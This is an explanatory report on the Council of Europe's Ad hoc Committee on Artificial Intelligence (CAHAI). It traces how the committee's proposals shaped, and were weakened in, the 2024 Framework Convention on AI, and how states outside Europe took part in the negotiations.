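# The Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) and its influence on international AI governance

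## What CAHAI was asked to do and what it produced

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was made up of government representatives from the Council of Europe's member states. From 2019 to 2021 it examined whether the Council should have a legal framework for artificial intelligence and what that framework could contain, and it ended by recommending a binding treaty. A successor committee negotiated that treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Its full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law".

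The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. It was founded in 1949, is based in Strasbourg and works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 47 member states while CAHAI was active (46 since Russia's expulsion in 2022), including every EU country as well as the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, it cannot legislate for its members, and its strongest tool is the treaty. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member has joined and which the European Court of Human Rights enforces.

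These treaties are made in stages. The Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body of the members' foreign ministers, gives a committee of government experts a mandate to negotiate a text, then adopts the result and opens it for signature. Signing shows that a state intends to join, but the treaty binds it only once it ratifies under its own procedures. CAHAI's *Feasibility Study* (2020) warned that a government can vote for a treaty and sign it but never ratify it. States outside the organisation can usually join too, if the Committee of Ministers invites them and all existing parties agree. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime had 64 parties in 2020, well above the number of members. CAHAI's work came before these stages, because it had not been asked to negotiate a treaty.

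### Mandate and membership

The Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI on 11 September 2019, after a conference in Helsinki that February had built support for the idea. According to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page, the committee's task was to examine the "feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework covering AI from its design to its use, based on the organisation's standards and broad consultation. A legal framework can be a treaty, a recommendation or a mixture. A later Council of Europe overview of the organisation's AI work describes the task as examining the feasibility of "a legally binding instrument", which is narrower than the original wording and reflects the eventual outcome.

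CAHAI brought together governments, international organisations, companies and civil society groups. The Council of Europe's factsheet *Terms of reference and activities of the CAHAI* lists 129 representatives as of April 2021: the 47 member states, six observer states, 24 other Council of Europe bodies, nine international organisations, 26 internet companies and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations. Only the member states were full members. Gregor Strojin, an adviser to the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court, chaired the committee.

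Three working groups did most of the drafting and preparation. The Policy Development Group contributed to the Feasibility Study and later worked on impact assessment and on AI in the public sector. The Consultations and Outreach Group ran the 2021 consultation. The Legal Frameworks Group, which first met in February 2021, prepared the elements of a possible treaty. The full committee held six plenary meetings, the first in late 2019 and the last from 30 November to 2 December 2021.

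### What the law already covered

CAHAI spent its first year finding out which rules already applied to AI. Alessandro Mantelero of the University of Turin analysed international instruments in data protection, health, democracy and justice. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 116 documents on "ethical AI" and found that they agreed on generic principles but disagreed sharply about how to put them into practice. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether this meant publishing source code, opening training data to audit or something else. CAHAI also polled its own participants. By autumn 2020, thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had adopted laws on specific AI systems, such as self-driving cars.

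From this material CAHAI concluded that there was no legal vacuum. Human rights treaties apply whether or not a machine takes the decision. The gaps it identified in the Feasibility Study were more particular:

- Existing rights are broad, and judges may differ on what they require of AI. The right to a fair trial, for example, contains no explicit right to examine and challenge evidence that an AI system produced.
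- No treaty explicitly guaranteed human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability for AI in general. The nearest was Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty as revised in 2018. It covers only personal data, and its protection against "solely" automated decisions can evaporate if an official glances at the output before approving it.
- People can go to court when a system breaches their rights. The routes to redress are much less developed when the damage is to an election or to the legal system as a whole.

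CAHAI added that patchy rules leave developers unsure of their duties and could hamper cross-border trade. At a working-group meeting in October 2020, some members asked for more precision about where existing standards fail and argued that regulation should go no further than necessary.

### Choosing a treaty

The Feasibility Study weighed several legal forms. An additional protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have carried the most symbolic weight, but it was ill-suited to detailed requirements and would have sent more cases to the overloaded European Court of Human Rights. Revising Convention 108+ would have let existing data protection authorities take on AI, but the treaty was limited to personal data and states had only just finished revising it. Non-binding instruments such as recommendations and guidelines, often called soft law, are quick to adopt and easy to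 amend but cannot be enforced.

That left a new treaty, either a full convention with specific rights and duties or a framework convention, which sets general principles and lets each party choose how to carry them out. CAHAI thought that too much detail might deter states from signing or hold back useful research. A framework convention lowers that risk, but after ratifying it, a state would have to pass further legislation before a person could invoke its principles in a national court.

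The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020) of the Policy Development Group's meeting on 15 and 16 October 2020 shows how the group got from this list to a preference. Members first disagreed over the study's introduction. Some wanted it not to mention a legally binding response, so that all options stayed open and none had an advantage. Others replied that a bare list of options would give CAHAI no guidance. On the chapter about legal form, some delegates argued that soft law benefits countries by guiding national lawmaking and helping domestic hard law develop. Others called for a "comprehensive umbrella convention" covering all aspects of AI, with standards for particular domains beneath it, and some stressed that countries outside Europe could join.

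The group then compromised on a binding "mother convention or framework convention" as the main instrument, supplemented by soft-law instruments where extra guidance was necessary. The Secretariat, the permanent staff who serviced the committee and wrote the report, had asked the group to be as clear as possible about the form it favoured. The report does not identify the delegations in this exchange, so it is unclear which governments held which view or how many were on each side. Delegations that praised soft law did not necessarily oppose a treaty.

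The October meeting set the direction, but the final study, which CAHAI adopted on 17 December 2020, stated the agreement less firmly. Its introduction calls for a "legal response" and avoids the word "binding", so the objectors seem to have won that point. It concludes that an appropriate framework "will likely" combine binding and non-binding instruments, and that further work "could include" a binding one. The question was still open in 2021, when a Council of Europe drafting paper offered preamble text that would fit either a treaty or a recommendation.

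### The 2021 consultation

CAHAI next sought the views of outside institutions, not individuals, as the Council of Europe explained in *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*. It approved a questionnaire of about fifty questions at its fourth plenary, on 26 February 2021. The consultation ran from 30 March to 9 May and drew 260 responses. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) reports that 234 came from organisations based in Europe, 17 from North America, seven from Asia and one each from South America and Africa. Civil society supplied 31% of the responses, governments and public administrations 28%, academia 20% and business 19%.

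Among respondents, 85% disagreed that self-regulation by companies was enough to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and 74% disagreed that existing legal instruments were enough. Binding law was the top answer to all three questions about how to treat AI systems at different levels of risk.

| Risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding law | Ban | Moratorium | Self-regulation |
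|---|---|---|---|---|
| High impact, high probability | 51.9% | 28.8% | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Low impact, high probability | 57.7% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 28.5% |
| High impact, low probability | 61.2% | 6.9% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Respondents ranked justice and law enforcement as the riskiest areas by a wide margin. More than nine in ten wanted a human judge to review any decision made by an AI system in court proceedings. A smaller majority, 53%, supported prohibiting facial recognition in public spaces, while 25% opposed a prohibition. Civil society organisations were far more concerned about surveillance than any other group. They used the word almost 200 times in their comments on the riskiest applications, while businesses used it barely ten times.

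These figures fall short of a mandate for the treaty. The respondents were self-selected, and nine in ten were European. The three risk questions compared binding law with self-regulation, rather than a treaty with a recommendation by governments. One question, about which sectors needed a binding instrument, had no option for "none". The questions closest to the choice between a treaty and a recommendation were about whether particular mechanisms belonged in a binding or a non-binding instrument, and 79% put impact assessments in the binding one.

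The choice of a binding convention cannot have come from the consultation, because the working group had agreed on it five months before the consultation opened. By April 2021, with the questionnaire still open, the factsheet already described the Legal Frameworks Group's job as preparing elements of "a future binding legal instrument". The consultation could still strengthen that choice or help fill in the convention's content.

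### The Possible Elements

CAHAI adopted its last paper at its final plenary (Council of Europe, *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting*, 2021) and sent it to the Committee of Ministers. The Legal Frameworks Group had drafted the part on a binding instrument, and the Policy Development Group had drafted the part on companion instruments. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, supported the work with research on governance processes and practical tools, which it published as *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022).

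The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), the version sent to the ministers, drops the previous year's hedging. It sets out CAHAI's position that the framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument", meaning one treaty for all sectors, with sectoral instruments to follow where needed. The paper outlines what such a treaty should contain, from definitions and risk classification to human oversight, but includes no treaty articles. It leaves the ministers to decide whether to open negotiations.

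### Was it the first?

The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page describes the Convention as the "first-ever international legally binding treaty in this field". This suggests that CAHAI was the first intergovernmental effort toward a binding AI treaty, though that depends on how broadly the field is defined.

The claim does not hold if the field includes weapons. Governments had discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in a formal expert group since 2017. Some wanted the talks to produce a new binding treaty, but by the end of 2019 the talks had produced only non-binding guiding principles. CAHAI could not have taken up the subject because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence. Respondents to the 2021 consultation still raised autonomous weapons, and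 the analysis of their answers noted that military uses were outside the organisation's competence.

The Council of Europe had begun setting standards for AI before it created CAHAI. Its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts in December 2018. Guidelines on AI and data protection followed in January 2019, a ministers' declaration on algorithmic manipulation in February and a recommendation from the Commissioner for Human Rights in May. None of these was binding. Convention 108+ was a treaty, but it covered automated decisions only as part of data protection and had not yet entered into force. The idea of a general AI treaty also had support outside CAHAI. In October 2020, more than a year before CAHAI's final paper, the Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of national parliamentarians, recommended a binding instrument, "possibly in the form of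 a convention".

CAHAI appears to have been the first intergovernmental committee with a mandate to examine a general legal framework for civilian AI across all sectors, and the first to recommend a binding treaty for it. The main evidence is CAHAI's own mapping, which found no comprehensive treaty on AI and mostly non-binding initiatives elsewhere. Because the mapping mainly covered existing instruments, it is good evidence that no such treaty had been completed, but weaker evidence that no other governments had begun similar efforts.

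CAHAI's mandate ended at the end of 2021, and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) succeeded it in 2022. CAI negotiated the Convention, which the Committee of Ministers adopted on 17 May 2024. CAI then worked on a method for assessing the impact of AI systems. Its mandate ended in 2025, and the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies replaced it.

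## What the 2024 treaty kept from CAHAI's proposals and what it dropped

The Convention has the structure that CAHAI proposed: one treaty for all sectors, with general principles, measures scaled to risk, national oversight and a body in which the parties meet. Its provisions on the rights individuals can claim and the duties of private companies are much weaker than those CAHAI proposed. The table compares twelve proposals in CAHAI's Possible Elements, in the version the Council of Europe put before its ministers, with the treaty as opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024).

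| Proposal | Possible Elements | Convention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties for public and private actors | ¶12: the treaty applies whoever carries out the activity | Art. 3(1): full duties for public authorities and those acting for them; each party chooses how to address other private actors | Weakened |
| Six definitions | ¶13: AI system, lifecycle, AI provider, AI user, AI subject, unlawful harm | Art. 2: AI system only | One kept, five dropped |
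| Direct individual rights | ¶17: some direct rights alongside duties on states | Arts. 4–16: duties on states | Dropped |
| Risk classes | ¶¶18–19: categories such as low, high and unacceptable risk | Arts. 1(2) and 16(2): measures graduated by severity and probability, without categories | Dropped |
| Bans and moratoria | ¶21: the treaty makes them possible for unacceptable risks | Art. 16(4): each party assesses whether it needs them | Weakened |
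| Human review of decisions | ¶34: mandatory right in the public sector, with exceptions | Art. 15(1): "effective procedural guarantees", with no mention of human review | Weakened |
| Notice that one is dealing with an AI system | ¶40: a right to know | Art. 15(2): parties "seek to ensure" notice, as appropriate | Weakened |
| Whistle-blower protection | ¶41: a dedicated provision | No article | Dropped |
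| Civil liability | ¶42: examine the need for a common approach | Art. 9: general duty to ensure accountability | Dropped |
| National supervisory authorities | ¶43: consider requiring them | Art. 26: mandatory independent oversight mechanisms | Kept |
| Committee of the parties | ¶44: a committee to support implementation | Art. 23: Conference of the Parties | Kept |
| National security and defence | ¶6: defence excluded, national security left open | Art. 3(4) excludes defence; Art. 3(2) exempts national security | Defence exclusion kept; security exemption added |

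CAHAI had itself been cautious on some of these issues. It had asked only for a closer look at civil liability, because it expected national law to cover most cases. On individual rights, it said it would "tend to favour" a mixture of direct rights and state duties. The treaty is firmer on oversight, because Article 26 makes independent oversight compulsory, whereas CAHAI had suggested that negotiators consider national authorities. However, a party may give the job to an existing body, and oversight units may sit inside government bodies, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty.

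The treaty also kept several proposals that are not in the table. Article 7 covers human dignity, Article 10 covers non-discrimination, Article 13 encourages supervised test environments for new systems, and Article 19 calls for public debate.

### When the proposals fell out

Early drafts of the treaty were much closer to the Possible Elements. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a study by a legal scholar at Lund University, compared the versions that CAI made public. The "Zero Draft" of June 2022 applied to public and private actors. It used the terms "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject", and it gave AI subjects the right to see relevant records, have a human review a decision and know that they were dealing with an AI system. A revised draft from early 2023 was largely the same.

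The July 2023 draft removed the three terms, the direct coverage of private actors and most of the rights. It kept a right to know that one is interacting with an AI system and, where appropriate, an option to deal with a human, but the final Article 15(2) includes neither the right nor the option.

This sequence suggests that CAHAI's proposals shaped the starting text and that governments then weakened it in negotiations. CAI's chair and the Secretariat had prepared the revised Zero Draft, so its closeness to CAHAI's paper does not show that governments had accepted the content. The Council of Europe keeps the negotiating positions confidential, so it is mostly unknown who asked for each cut. Critics blame non-European states such as the United States for part of the dilution.

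Other proposals lasted longer. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who followed the negotiations for the Parliamentary Assembly, reports in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that earlier versions contained an article on whistle-blowers and that the December 2023 draft still referred to human review.

### The private-sector clause

The treaty's scope was the most disputed issue in the negotiations. Article 3(1)(a) applies the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" and to declare whether it will do so by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI or by taking "other appropriate measures".

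The December 2023 draft offered three options for private actors. Option A covered them in full, while options B and C treated them separately. Before the final plenary in March 2024, negotiators added versions that let states opt out of covering private actors. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted one of these, because it kept full coverage as the default. The drafting group, which admitted only potential parties to the treaty, then introduced the present clause, which has no default. Ævarsdóttir complained that the plenary had no time to analyse or debate it properly.

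Suppose a private company uses an AI system to rank job applicants and rejects those with the lowest scores. Under both CAHAI's proposals and the 2024 treaty, the company's duties would come mainly from national law, because a treaty binds states. The two texts differ in what that law would have to include.

The Possible Elements would require the state to regulate the company's system even if the company had no link to government. An initial review would place the system in a risk class, and clear signs of risk would lead to a full impact assessment. Because the ranking informs a decision about a person's significant interests, the applicant would also have the safeguards in paragraph 40. These include being told that an AI system played a part in the decision, choosing to deal with a human, and challenging the decision before a national authority. National law could make proportionate exceptions.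 The applicant would not have the mandatory right to human review, which CAHAI proposed only for the public sector.

A job applicant's position under the Convention depends on the state's declaration. The Council of Europe's explanatory report names staff recruitment among the uses whose effects parties should consider, so a party could hardly ignore recruitment, but it has much more freedom in choosing what measures to take.

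When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page. Its measures on non-discrimination (Article 10) and risk management (Article 16) would therefore have to cover the employer. If Norway judged that the ranking system could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 would require that a rejected applicant have enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to a competent authority. If a chatbot conducted the interview, Norway would also have to "seek to ensure" that applicants knew it was a chatbot, but the Convention would not entitle them to ask for a human interviewer.

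Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures", without naming any. The explanatory report allows these to be administrative or voluntary, so Ukraine could rely on official guidance or an industry code for the same employer. It would still have to act in line with the treaty's object and purpose, respect its existing human rights obligations and report on its measures within two years of becoming a party.

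Neither country had ratified the treaty by late October 2026, so both declarations are still statements of intent. The EU had made the only other declaration about private actors. Other signatories can wait until they ratify to make one.

Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because both let a state decide how to regulate companies. In the hiring case, though, they differ in practice. Once the treaty binds Norway, other parties could ask how its law meets specific articles on remedies and notice, while they could ask Ukraine only whether its measures were appropriate.

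### Bans, human review and national security

CAHAI wanted the treaty to allow a full or partial ban where a system posed an unacceptable risk and no equally effective alternative was available. It did not propose a list of banned systems, but it drew attention to biometric systems that identify people or infer their emotions, especially where they lead to mass surveillance, and to social scoring that determines access to essential services.

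Article 16(4) requires each party only to "assess the need" for a ban or another measure, and only for uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty omits CAHAI's two examples, but the Council of Europe's explanatory report keeps CAHAI's conditions for using bans. It reserves bans for unacceptable risks and recommends review procedures so that states can lift them. CAHAI had also wanted negotiators to consider bans on researching and developing certain systems. Article 3(3) instead exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

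Human review and whistle-blower protection also ended up in the explanatory report. The report states fairly firmly that where an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, effective safeguards should include human oversight, such as review before or after the decision. Protecting whistle-blowers from retaliation is only "one option, in some cases". The report can help explain the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it, so neither passage creates a duty.

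CAHAI thought that national security and "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses, needed further discussion. The negotiators settled the question of national security in Article 3(2), which exempts parties from applying the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still comply with international human rights law. The exemption does not cover ordinary police work or dual-use systems used for purposes other than national security.

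Ævarsdóttir thought the national security exemption was unjustified because the European Convention on Human Rights already applies to national security measures and requires any interference with rights to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. She also objected that states would have to report on their treatment of private actors but not on their use of the exemption.

### From CAHAI's four steps to the HUDERIA method

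CAHAI proposed a non-binding method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it called HUDERIA. Every system would have an initial review. Only those with clear signs of risk would normally need the full assessment, which had four steps:

1. Identify the relevant risks.
2. Assess the impact, taking account of its likelihood and severity.
3. Assess governance, including who is responsible for reducing the harm and whose rights are at stake.
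4. Choose measures to reduce the harm and keep evaluating them.

The assessment would not weigh harms against benefits, leaving for a later stage whether a legitimate interest could justify the system despite its harms. CAHAI expected effects on democracy and the rule of law to be harder to assess than effects on human rights, where states' obligations are clearer. It suggested using harm to human rights as a guide to the other two. For example, a system that interferes with the right to free elections also damages democracy.

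The Alan Turing Institute proposed a fuller procedure. It began with a preliminary analysis of the system's context and risks, followed by consultation with the people affected and then the impact assessment itself. It ended with an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the project had met its goals for protecting rights.

CAI adopted its HUDERIA methodology in November 2024, after the treaty had opened for signature. The method consists of a context-based risk analysis, a stakeholder engagement process, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan, with repeated reviews over the system's life. The first three parts closely follow the Turing proposal, and the mitigation plan resembles CAHAI's fourth step. The assurance case and CAHAI's separate governance assessment are no longer main components.

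The division between binding and non-binding rules is close to what CAHAI wanted. Article 16 obliges parties to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, while HUDERIA is an optional method for assessing them. The article includes many of the same elements as CAHAI's steps, such as context, severity, probability and the views of those affected. It adds documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. The explanatory report differs from CAHAI on one point by allowing assessments to consider a system's expected benefits.

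### How strong is the treaty?

Much of the criticism appeared around CAI's final plenary in March 2024. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), which Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and many other organisations signed, asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The request on defence went further than CAHAI had thought legally possible.

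The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, took part in the negotiations as a member of the EU's delegation. The EDPS (2024) warned that the treaty's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply it differently, undermining the common legal framework it was meant to create. The EDPS also regretted the absence of "red lines" (outright prohibitions), which it noted had received very broad support in CAHAI. The Possible Elements only partly support this claim, since they proposed a way to impose bans but did not specify which systems to ban.

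The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions objected to qualifiers such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", which it thought would make the duties harder to enforce. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, compared the draft with CAHAI's work and found it fell short of the expectations CAHAI's final report had raised. He still thought the Conference of the Parties could develop the treaty over time, as similar committees had done for the Council of Europe's data protection and cybercrime treaties.

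The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) gave its formal opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), on 18 April 2024. It welcomed the treaty and accepted that general wording was necessary to accommodate different legal systems, but called the private-sector clause "a significant loophole" and noted that it departed from CAHAI's position. PACE proposed eleven amendments, including a reference to human review, a duty to create mechanisms for bans and an article protecting whistle-blowers, but none is in the final articles. It did not try to amend the private-sector clause, because Ævarsdóttir considered it unrealistic to reopen that compromise. Instead, it urged member states to declare that they would apply the treaty fully to private actors.

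Civil society groups differed over how much the treaty's flaws mattered. EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, criticised the imprecise language and the lack of a principle on health and the environment in *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate*. Global Partners Digital (2024), which had also campaigned for stronger safeguards, was "cautiously optimistic" despite the private-sector clause, the security exemption and the missing red lines.

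In the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters defended the treaty's general wording, arguing that broad principles can apply to many situations and remain useful as the technology changes. The parties already have human rights laws and ways to enforce them, so the treaty is meant to make states apply those laws to AI without creating new rights. The drafters also expected states that had chosen other measures for private actors to develop their approach over time. Part of this argument goes back to CAHAI, which had warned against duplicating existing human rights law and against writing detailed technical rules into the treaty.

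Stoyanova partly supports the drafters, arguing that the treaty lacks risk classes because it is more abstract, and that this does not necessarily weaken its obligations. States must make AI activities consistent with human rights law, and the treaty's principles could help develop that law. However, she concludes from her study of the drafts that the negotiations lowered the concrete level of protection.

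The drafters' argument justifies short, general articles better than it justifies the private-sector clause. A framework convention can apply general principles to companies and public authorities alike, as option A would have done. It can also include individual rights. Ævarsdóttir pointed to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, which refers to them. The cuts to CAHAI's proposals on these two points were therefore political choices, not requirements of the framework form.

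### The framework form as a precedent

The form could also suit later treaties on AI safety. States can first agree on principles and institutions, then add specific duties when they know more about the risks or have more political support. For example, governments trying to protect the ozone layer agreed on general duties in the Vienna Convention of 1985, then on limits for particular chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The EDPS cited the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, whose additional protocol prohibits human cloning, as a precedent for red lines on AI.

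So far, the Convention provides little for a safety treaty to build on. None of its 36 articles creates duties specific to general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, and CAHAI had not proposed any. Article 2 defines AI systems broadly enough to cover those built on such models, but the research exemption leaves much of the work before release outside the Convention. Article 25 does require parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research.

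The preamble mentions the possibility of further instruments, and Article 23 lets the parties consider adding to the treaty, but no article requires them to negotiate anything more. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Specific duties for the most capable models would therefore be easier to add in an optional protocol, which would bind only the states that chose to join.

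## How states outside Europe took part and what came of it

CAHAI hoped that states outside Europe would join the treaty. Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States sat on the committee as observers. According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on seven interviews about the later treaty talks, observer states could speak, submit written comments and take part in working groups, but only member states could make decisions.

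Companies and civil society groups had the same rights as observer states. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, took part in the plenaries and in the two working groups that drafted the Possible Elements. Global Government Forum's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) reported that about 150 people attended the online plenary of July 2020, including delegates from all six observer states and all 47 members. CAHAI's volume *Towards Regulation of AI Systems*, published that December, included case studies of national policy in Israel, Japan and Mexico.

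CAI worked in much the same way. Under its terms of reference, each member state had one vote and funding for one representative to attend. Non-member states had no vote and covered their own costs. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined the original six, so eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations, according to the Council of Europe announcement in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

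Taking part in CAI also gave non-member states a legal advantage. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), non-member states that helped draft the Convention may sign it at any time, while others must wait until it is in force and the Committee of Ministers invites them to join.

### Why CAHAI wanted a treaty open to the world

In the Possible Elements, CAHAI argued that a treaty with members outside Europe would have more impact and put competitors under similar rules, because AI companies, researchers and systems operate across borders. It thought the Council of Europe's standards were universal enough for other states to accept. It recommended a text that would make joining easy for states that shared those standards.

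CAHAI's precedents were the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which had 66 parties at the end of 2021, and Convention 108 on data protection, which had 55. The Council of Europe had 47 members at the time, so at least 19 parties to the Budapest Convention were non-members, compared with eight for Convention 108. GPPi (2026), a Berlin policy institute, still cites both treaties as evidence that the Council of Europe can set rules beyond Europe.

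The comparison with cybercrime has a weakness, because the AI treaty offers less concrete benefits than the Budapest Convention. When a state joins that convention, its police can immediately get other parties' help in obtaining electronic evidence held abroad. For the AI treaty, Hoxtell mentions guidance for countries with little experience of regulating AI and a say in the Conference of the Parties, where early members can shape the rules.

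### Bargaining over companies and national security

The six observer states were already taking part in CAHAI when it recommended the same duties for public and private actors, so their presence alone did not keep companies out of its proposals. They gained much more leverage in CAI, where governments were drafting a treaty that the non-members could refuse to sign.

CAI first read the Zero Draft in September 2022. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that some delegations, "particularly from non-European States", wanted to settle the treaty's overall direction before going through the details. They argued that a potentially global treaty should reflect more than a European point of view. Some delegations, which the minutes do not name, also suggested focusing mainly on the public sector.

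Other sources identify the United States as the main advocate of that position. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf. They did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy. Congress had not agreed on a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies.

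In June 2023, Luca Bertuzzi published the American proposal in Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*. Under the proposal, the treaty would cover only public-sector AI unless a party declared that it also applied to other uses. Bertuzzi reported that the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel supported the Americans, and Hoxtell adds Japan. By early 2024, all five countries were threatening not to sign a treaty that covered companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

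Hoxtell concludes that the American "opt-in" model prevailed. That slightly overstates the result, because the 2023 proposal would have let a party ignore private companies and the final clause does not. Hoxtell credits the European Commission with securing the requirement that each party declare its approach. Even so, the United States avoided having to apply the treaty's detailed obligations to companies, which was what it most needed.

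The non-members had support within Europe for this outcome. The United Kingdom is a full member of the Council of Europe, with a vote. The European Commission and several EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, also thought that broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They could accept a compromise because the EU's own AI Act would apply to companies in the EU whatever the treaty required.

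Hoxtell found that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, while the Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree. The American position was partly strategic, because governments such as China's could then not join without accepting limits on their security agencies. EU governments regarded national security as their own responsibility and had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act. The United States eventually gave way.

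This account is based on a handful of interviews, but in one of them a Commission representative confirmed that the Commission lacked a mandate. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, which draws on Euractiv's reporting, also attributes the security exemption to the Commission's efforts to align the treaty with the AI Act. There is therefore good evidence that broad participation weakened the treaty on private companies, but broad participation does not explain the exemption for national security.

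### The closed drafting group

Civil society groups had helped to draft CAHAI's proposals, but CAI excluded them from drafting the treaty. In September 2022 it created a drafting group open only to "potential Parties", meaning the EU and the states that could join the treaty. Companies and civil society groups kept their seats in the plenary.

The change caused a dispute in January 2023. AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis and other observers wrote to CAI's chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, asking to join the drafting group or at least observe it. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that four member states supported closer observation. Schneider replied that civil society had already contributed extensively through CAHAI and that Council of Europe practice did not require every discussion to be open. He proposed holding plenaries before and after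 each drafting meeting so that observers could comment on the text and suggest wording. CAI endorsed his plan and kept the group closed.

Sources give two compatible explanations for why governments wanted privacy. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. Officials told Hoxtell that smaller meetings would be faster and more candid, and that leaks had been complicating the talks. Hoxtell reports that the Commission first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU governments sided with the United States and the United Kingdom.

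Euractiv's anonymous sources also alleged, more seriously, that CAI had never formally decided to create the group and that the Secretariat had written the decision into the minutes under American pressure. The list of decisions from the September meeting does include the group. The members could have reversed the decision in January but chose to uphold it.

Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes criticised the decision in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). They contrasted it with CAHAI, where civil society had attended every meeting for two years. Citing two treaties that CAHAI had also cited, they argued that CAI had followed the example of the cybercrime treaty, which focused on police cooperation, when it should have followed the open process that modernised Convention 108.

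Schneider's safeguards worked only partly. Bertuzzi reported that by June 2023 CAI expected to hold four or five informal drafting meetings but only one plenary before adopting the text. Hoxtell found that observers had little time to comment and could not consult their own members because the drafts were confidential. Observers still influenced some passages, especially in the explanatory report. Company representatives had less reason to object, because they realised early that the treaty would not regulate them directly.

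The sharpest cuts to CAHAI's proposals appeared in the July 2023 draft, after the closed group had started work. Closed meetings made it easier for governments to weaken the text without defending their positions in public, but it is impossible to know whether open meetings would have kept those proposals in. Ministers and parliaments could reject the result, and civil society could not have outvoted the governments even in open meetings.

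### What the compromises achieved

The main defence of the compromises is that a stricter treaty would have had little effect outside Europe. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* pointed out during the final talks that the treaty would lose power and reach without American, Canadian and Japanese signatures. Schneider argued in an essay for Chatham House that AI needs a concerted, but not necessarily uniform, international response. On this view, flexible rules for many countries are better than strict rules for a few European ones, particularly when the EU already has detailed legislation.

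The defence depends on those countries joining. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the Convention had 21 signatories by late October 2026: fifteen member states, the EU and five of the eleven non-member states that had negotiated it.

| Non-member state | Seat in CAHAI | Signed the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | 11 February 2025 |
| Holy See | Yes | No |
| Israel | Yes | 5 September 2024 |
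| Japan | Yes | 11 February 2025 |
| Mexico | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes | 5 September 2024 |
| Argentina | No | No |
| Australia | No | No |
| Costa Rica | No | No |
| Peru | No | No |
| Uruguay | No | 2 September 2025 |

Four of CAHAI's six observer states have signed the Framework Convention on AI, compared with one of the five states that joined the process later. This difference is weak evidence of CAHAI's influence, because the four signatories (Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States) had also pushed hardest for flexibility in how the treaty applies to companies, which they obtained.

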